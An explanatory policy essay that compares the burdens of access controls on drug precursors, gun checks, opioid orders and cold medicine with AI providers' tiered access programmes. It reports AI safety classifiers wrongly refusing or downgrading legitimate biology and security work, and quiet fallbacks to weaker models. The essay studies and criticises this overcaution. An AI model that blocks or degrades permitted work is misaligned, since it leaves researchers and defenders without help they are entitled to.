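The most visible cost for companies that trade in drug precursors is staff time, which the European Commission valued at €35.65 an hour in its 2025 impact assessment.

| Duty under the current EU rules | Small or medium-sized firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Applying for a licence | 4.7 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Renewing a licence | 6.0 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Obtaining one customer declaration | 3.6 hours | 2.1 hours |
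| Declarations per year | 38 | 336 |
| Yearly cost of declarations | about €4,900 | about €24,900 |
| Annual report | €683 | €1,968 |

A large firm pays more in total but less per declaration, about €75 compared with almost €130 for a smaller one. About half of the small firms that answered the Commission's survey earned less than 5 percent of their turnover from precursors, and such a firm might decide that they aren't worth the paperwork.

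Firms told the Commission's consultants that waiting for import and export permits was worse than filling in the forms. Export permits took weeks, and import permits could take a couple of months. Exporters had to pay for storage while they waited. The Commission's cost figures count working hours, so they leave out the cost of these delays.

The hours come from a survey that 81 firms completed and another 759 respondents opened but didn't finish. Only four of the 81 firms had fewer than ten employees, although most firms in the chemical industry are that small. Of the 42 small and medium-sized firms that answered, 22 thought the rules mostly avoided unnecessary burdens and 10 thought they didn't. But firms that found the rules too burdensome may have stopped selling precursors or given up on the questionnaire.

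The Commission expects its proposed reform to save businesses €19.8 million a year. It reached this figure by subtracting one-off costs, mostly €7.7 million for checking products against the new ban, from the yearly savings. It therefore fits only the first year, and the saving after that would be about €27 million. (Much of this depends on excusing firms from customer checks altogether.)

EESC's *New rules on drug precursors*, an opinion from an EU advisory committee, recommends waiving or sharply reducing licence fees for universities and research institutes. It also calls for simpler notifications for small quantities of designer precursors, and warns that banning whole groups of substances could leave laboratories unsure which ones they are allowed to hold.

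### Where the 60 percent came from

The Commission set these costs against its estimate that the reform could cut the supply of designer precursors and other unlisted chemicals to drug makers by 60 percent. It based the estimate on what happened after the EU listed several designer precursors in 2020. Seizures of amphetamine and methamphetamine precursors fell from around 10 tonnes a quarter to 2 tonnes by 2022, and the Commission estimated that the trade was 60 percent smaller than it would have been without the listing. It expects the reform to have a similar effect for about two years.

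Seizures are a poor measure of what drug makers can get. They fall when traffickers import less, but also when traffickers switch to a chemical that customs officers don't yet recognise, and a new listing gives them a reason to switch. Authorities seized 57,000 kilograms of one designer precursor in the seven years it circulated before the EU listed it, and 62 kilograms in the three years after. Traffickers had evidently abandoned that chemical, but the drop doesn't show that drug makers ran short of ingredients. The Commission notes that the benefits of listing are often temporary because new precursors emerge.

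In the *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2025), the European Commission's internal reviewers asked how reliably anyone could judge whether the draft's measures were proportionate, when it was unclear how much they would improve health, reduce crime or slow innovation. They also wanted better evidence that the existing paperwork was a real problem and that removing some of it would be safe. The 60 percent figure in the final version is still based on seizures.

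### Mistakes and delays in gun checks

A gun background check can go wrong when a buyer has a similar name and date of birth to someone with a felony conviction, or when a database still shows an arrest after the court dropped the case. The FBI answers about nine in ten checks immediately, and its staff must review the rest.

The three-business-day rule limits most delays, but a buyer whom the FBI refuses has to appeal. In January 2016 the FBI stopped working on appeals so that its staff could keep up with a surge in new checks. About 7,000 appeals were waiting, according to USA Today. Buyers who keep running into the same mistake can ask the FBI to keep their details on file and give them a number for future purchases, which saves them time but gives them less privacy.

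Counting successful appeals doesn't give the rate of wrongful refusal. Some people never appeal, perhaps because they don't know why the FBI refused them or don't think one gun is worth the trouble. Others win only because they cleared their record after a refusal that was correct at the time.

Permits can take much longer than background checks. In April 2015 Carol Bowne, who had a restraining order against a former boyfriend, applied for a gun permit in Berlin Township, New Jersey. State law gave the police 30 days to decide. She was still waiting in June when the former boyfriend stabbed her to death. Nobody can know whether a gun would have saved her, but even a permit law that reduces homicides overall can delay people who have good reason to hurry.

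### Patients whose pharmacy reaches its limit

Limits on opioid orders can do more harm than limits on cold medicine, because a patient who suddenly runs out may suffer withdrawal as well as pain. After the 2021 settlement, the big wholesalers tightened their limits on what each pharmacy could order. The New York Times reported in 2023 that patients were having trouble getting opioids and controlled drugs for anxiety and attention disorders.

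Pharmacies often don't know how much they're allowed to order. The secrecy makes sense, since a corrupt pharmacy that knew its limit could order just below it every month. But an honest pharmacy next to a cancer clinic can't plan around a limit it doesn't know, and its patients have no way to appeal to a wholesaler. There seems to be no national count of prescriptions that went unfilled for this reason.

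Research suggests that patients can be harmed when their opioid doses fall. Agnoli and colleagues (2021), in *JAMA*, studied more than 113,000 Americans on stable, fairly high doses of opioids. After a dose reduction began, patients had 9.3 overdose or withdrawal events per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 without a reduction. Doctors may have reduced doses for the patients they were already worried about, which would exaggerate the difference. Doctors were also supposed to be managing these reductions, which isn't the case when a pharmacy runs out.

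### Waiting for access to a model

AI companies publish much less about delays than the European Commission does. Anthropic's targets are two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but it doesn't say how late its Red Team reviews are running. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud company wait about five more business days after approval. OpenAI sets no target in its guide to Daybreak.

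A two-week wait is short compared with the wait for a chemical import permit, but security work can be more urgent. If an intruder is inside a hospital's network, even two days is too long to wait for help responding. Organisations therefore need to apply before anything goes wrong, which is easier for a bank with a compliance department than for a small clinic.

Delay generally favours the buyer in a gun check but not the applicant in an AI review, who has no special access until the company decides. Anthropic reduces this burden by giving applicants for its higher tiers access to any lower tier they qualify for during the review.

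### Small firms, independent researchers and foreigners

A freelance software security tester would have to register a company to apply for either provider's offensive tier. At Anthropic, a one-person firm with a recent credit for a published flaw might qualify if it also meets the security requirements. Without such a credential, the firm needs two certified testers, so she can't qualify alone, however skilled she is.

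OpenAI also gives some people with the same approval different access. An employee with Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra if the employer's workspace has Red approval, but a freelancer with Daybreak Blue is held to the standard safeguards on that model. OpenAI can reasonably expect an approved employer to supervise its staff, but the freelancer still gets more refusals when doing the same work.

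Applicants outside the United States have had less dependable access. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reported that Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved US organisations after the government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models in the summer. Anthropic doesn't mention nationality in its current description of who can apply for each tier, but it reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government, and some of the credentials it accepts come from British or American government schemes. A testing firm in Brazil would have to rely on international credentials.

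The rules are clearly harder for small and independent applicants to meet. Neither company has published approval figures by country or firm size, so it is unclear how many of them give up or are refused.

### What the provider keeps

Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that an identity check can leave the company with a passport scan, a photo or video, and a template of the person's facial geometry. Some jurisdictions treat such templates as biometric data. The consumer policy Techzine describes doesn't apply to business customers.

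For security work, a user's requests to a model may be more sensitive than the passport used to verify their identity. A pharmacy's logbook contains a customer's name and how much pseudoephedrine they bought. But if a hospital engineer uses a model to test the security of the hospital's systems, the provider's logs may contain the hospital's code and a description of how to break into those systems. Anyone who stole the logs would have a list of flaws that the hospital hadn't fixed yet.

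Anthropic says its exemptions from data retention and its planned customer-controlled storage are for organisations, so an independent researcher in the programme presumably has to let the company keep the data.

### How often do providers block honest work?

Anthropic told Axios in June that Fable's safeguards redirect some legitimate security work, but no one outside the company can say how much. The closest thing to a measured error rate comes from biology.

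After Anthropic updated its classifier in August 2026, biology requests fell back to an older model roughly 85 percent less often, according to IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies. Unless Anthropic also decided to accept more risk, most of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary by its own later standard. Calculating a rate of wrongful blocking would also require the total number of biology requests and the number of remaining fallbacks that are mistakes.

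Even a low error rate can be a nuisance for people who use AI agents, which carry out long jobs in many steps. Wybitul cites a filter that wrongly refuses roughly 0.5 percent of queries. If each step of a 500-step job ran that risk independently, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal would be 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92 percent. In practice, wrongful refusals cluster by subject, so most customers would rarely see one, while a virologist might see several in an afternoon.

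The remaining restrictions in Fable 5.1 mostly affect specialists. The model still routes requests that Anthropic considers dual-use to Claude Opus 5, and IntuitionLabs lists virology, toxicology and molecular design among the affected subjects. Many people who develop drugs routinely work on these subjects.

This has put Anthropic in an awkward position with scientists. Anthropic launched Claude Science, a research product, in June, and then offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to academic and non-profit laboratories. But it limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models, because Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. It was also working with the US government on a programme to give life-science professionals access to Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants.

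That access is still narrow. IntuitionLabs describes Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only, so a biologist without an invitation cannot apply, while a security firm that Anthropic turns down can apply again with better evidence after a week. The EU's proposed ban on designer precursors would be easier on researchers, since a laboratory could use a small quantity after notifying the authorities.

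### A decongestant that doesn't work

The 2005 law moved pseudoephedrine from open shelves to behind the counter. To keep many of their products on the shelves, manufacturers replaced it with phenylephrine. The new boxes looked much like the old ones, and for years the change seemed to spare customers most of the inconvenience.

Phenylephrine tablets don't clear a blocked nose. Finlay and colleagues noted in 2015 that there was little evidence they worked better than a placebo, and that the body can use only 38 percent of a dose, compared with all of a dose of pseudoephedrine. In September 2023, a panel of outside experts advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted unanimously that the evidence didn't show that the usual dose works. FDA staff told the panel that in 2022 shops had sold about 242 million packages containing oral phenylephrine, worth almost $1.8 billion, and about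 51 million packages of pseudoephedrine. Many of the phenylephrine products also contain drugs that do work, so customers didn't waste the whole $1.8 billion.

Withdrawing phenylephrine has been slow. The FDA issued its *Proposed Administrative Order (OTC000036)* on 8 November 2024. The public had until May 2025 to comment, and a final order would take effect one year after publication, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Proposal to Remove Oral Phenylephrine from the OTC Monograph*. RAPS's *FDA proposes removing oral phenylephrine from use* reported that an industry association objected and that an FDA official promised manufacturers enough time to change their products.

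FDA's *Key Information about Nonprescription, Over-the-Counter (OTC), Oral Phenylephrine* explains that companies can keep selling oral phenylephrine products until a final order. The products were still on sale in July 2026, when *Should DayQuil be legal?* (Richman, 2026) complained about the "glacial" process. Even if the FDA had finished that month, the tablets could have stayed in shops until July 2027.

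The cold-medicine experiment helps explain how a bad substitute can hide the cost of a control. Taken at face value, the published values imply that the average person would accept phenylephrine for $4.09 off but would want $9.68 off to go to the counter. If the two boxes cost the same, that person would take the phenylephrine, and the restriction would seem to cost only $4.09. But in 2014 companies were marketing both drugs as effective. Someone who knew that phenylephrine did nothing for a blocked nose would have wanted a much bigger discount to take it, or would have gone to the counter.

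Customers were unlikely to find out for themselves, because colds get better anyway. They didn't complain to the government about a restriction they thought they had avoided.

### Is a weaker model a fair substitute?

A weaker AI model is much better than a placebo. When Fable passes a student's question about how vaccines work to an older model, the answer may be just as good. But a chemist designing a molecule may be paying for the newest model because the older one isn't good enough. She may not be able to tell how much worse the older model's answer is, since she never sees the newer model's answer.

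A legitimate user who is switched to a weaker model should at least be told, so that she can check its work more carefully or ask for access. Developers also need to make their software check for refusals. IntuitionLabs notes that when Anthropic's developer interface declines a request, it returns the status code that normally means success, along with a separate field giving the reason. Software that doesn't check that field could miss the refusal.

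A substitute makes a control tolerable if an honest buyer who knew exactly how it differed would still accept it, or could easily get the original. Weak hydrogen peroxide passes this test for someone bleaching their hair. Phenylephrine doesn't, although customers who knew about the problem could at least ask for pseudoephedrine at the counter. Fable's fallback probably passes for most customers, but not for a toxicologist who needs the stronger model and hasn't been invited to use it.

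The ideal substitute would keep the legitimate use and remove the dangerous one, as drug companies have tried to do with tablets that are hard to turn into methamphetamine. A weaker model gives less help with both uses, to the hospital's engineer as well as the extortionist.

Anthropic could measure the hidden burden fairly easily by having both models answer a sample of redirected questions from verified biologists, then asking the biologists to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote which. If they noticed no difference, the burden of the fallback would be small. Any subjects where they strongly preferred the newer model's answers would be the ones that most needed an access programme.

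### The providers' reply

The best defence of access tiers is that they replace a blanket refusal, an argument Wybitul makes for screening. A malware analyst whom Anthropic would otherwise block can get Defense Access and continue working. Even if some applicants have to wait, that is a lighter burden than blocking the same work for everyone.

Blocking everyone may not be the right comparison. Selling pseudoephedrine from behind the counter burdens customers less than requiring a prescription, but more than selling it on the open shelf, as stores did before. Similarly, whether AI tiers have lightened the burden depends on how much a provider would have blocked without them.

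Tiers might even encourage a provider to keep its general safeguards too strict. Large security firms and drug companies are the customers best able to complain about wrongful blocks, but they have less reason to once they have special access. Independent researchers would still face the blocks, and the provider would be less likely to act on their complaints.

The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic made Fable stricter for programmers after the June shutdown, but its August update eased the biology restrictions for everyone, not only for the researchers it had invited. This change helped all customers who had ordinary medical questions, most of whom would never have applied for a special access tier.
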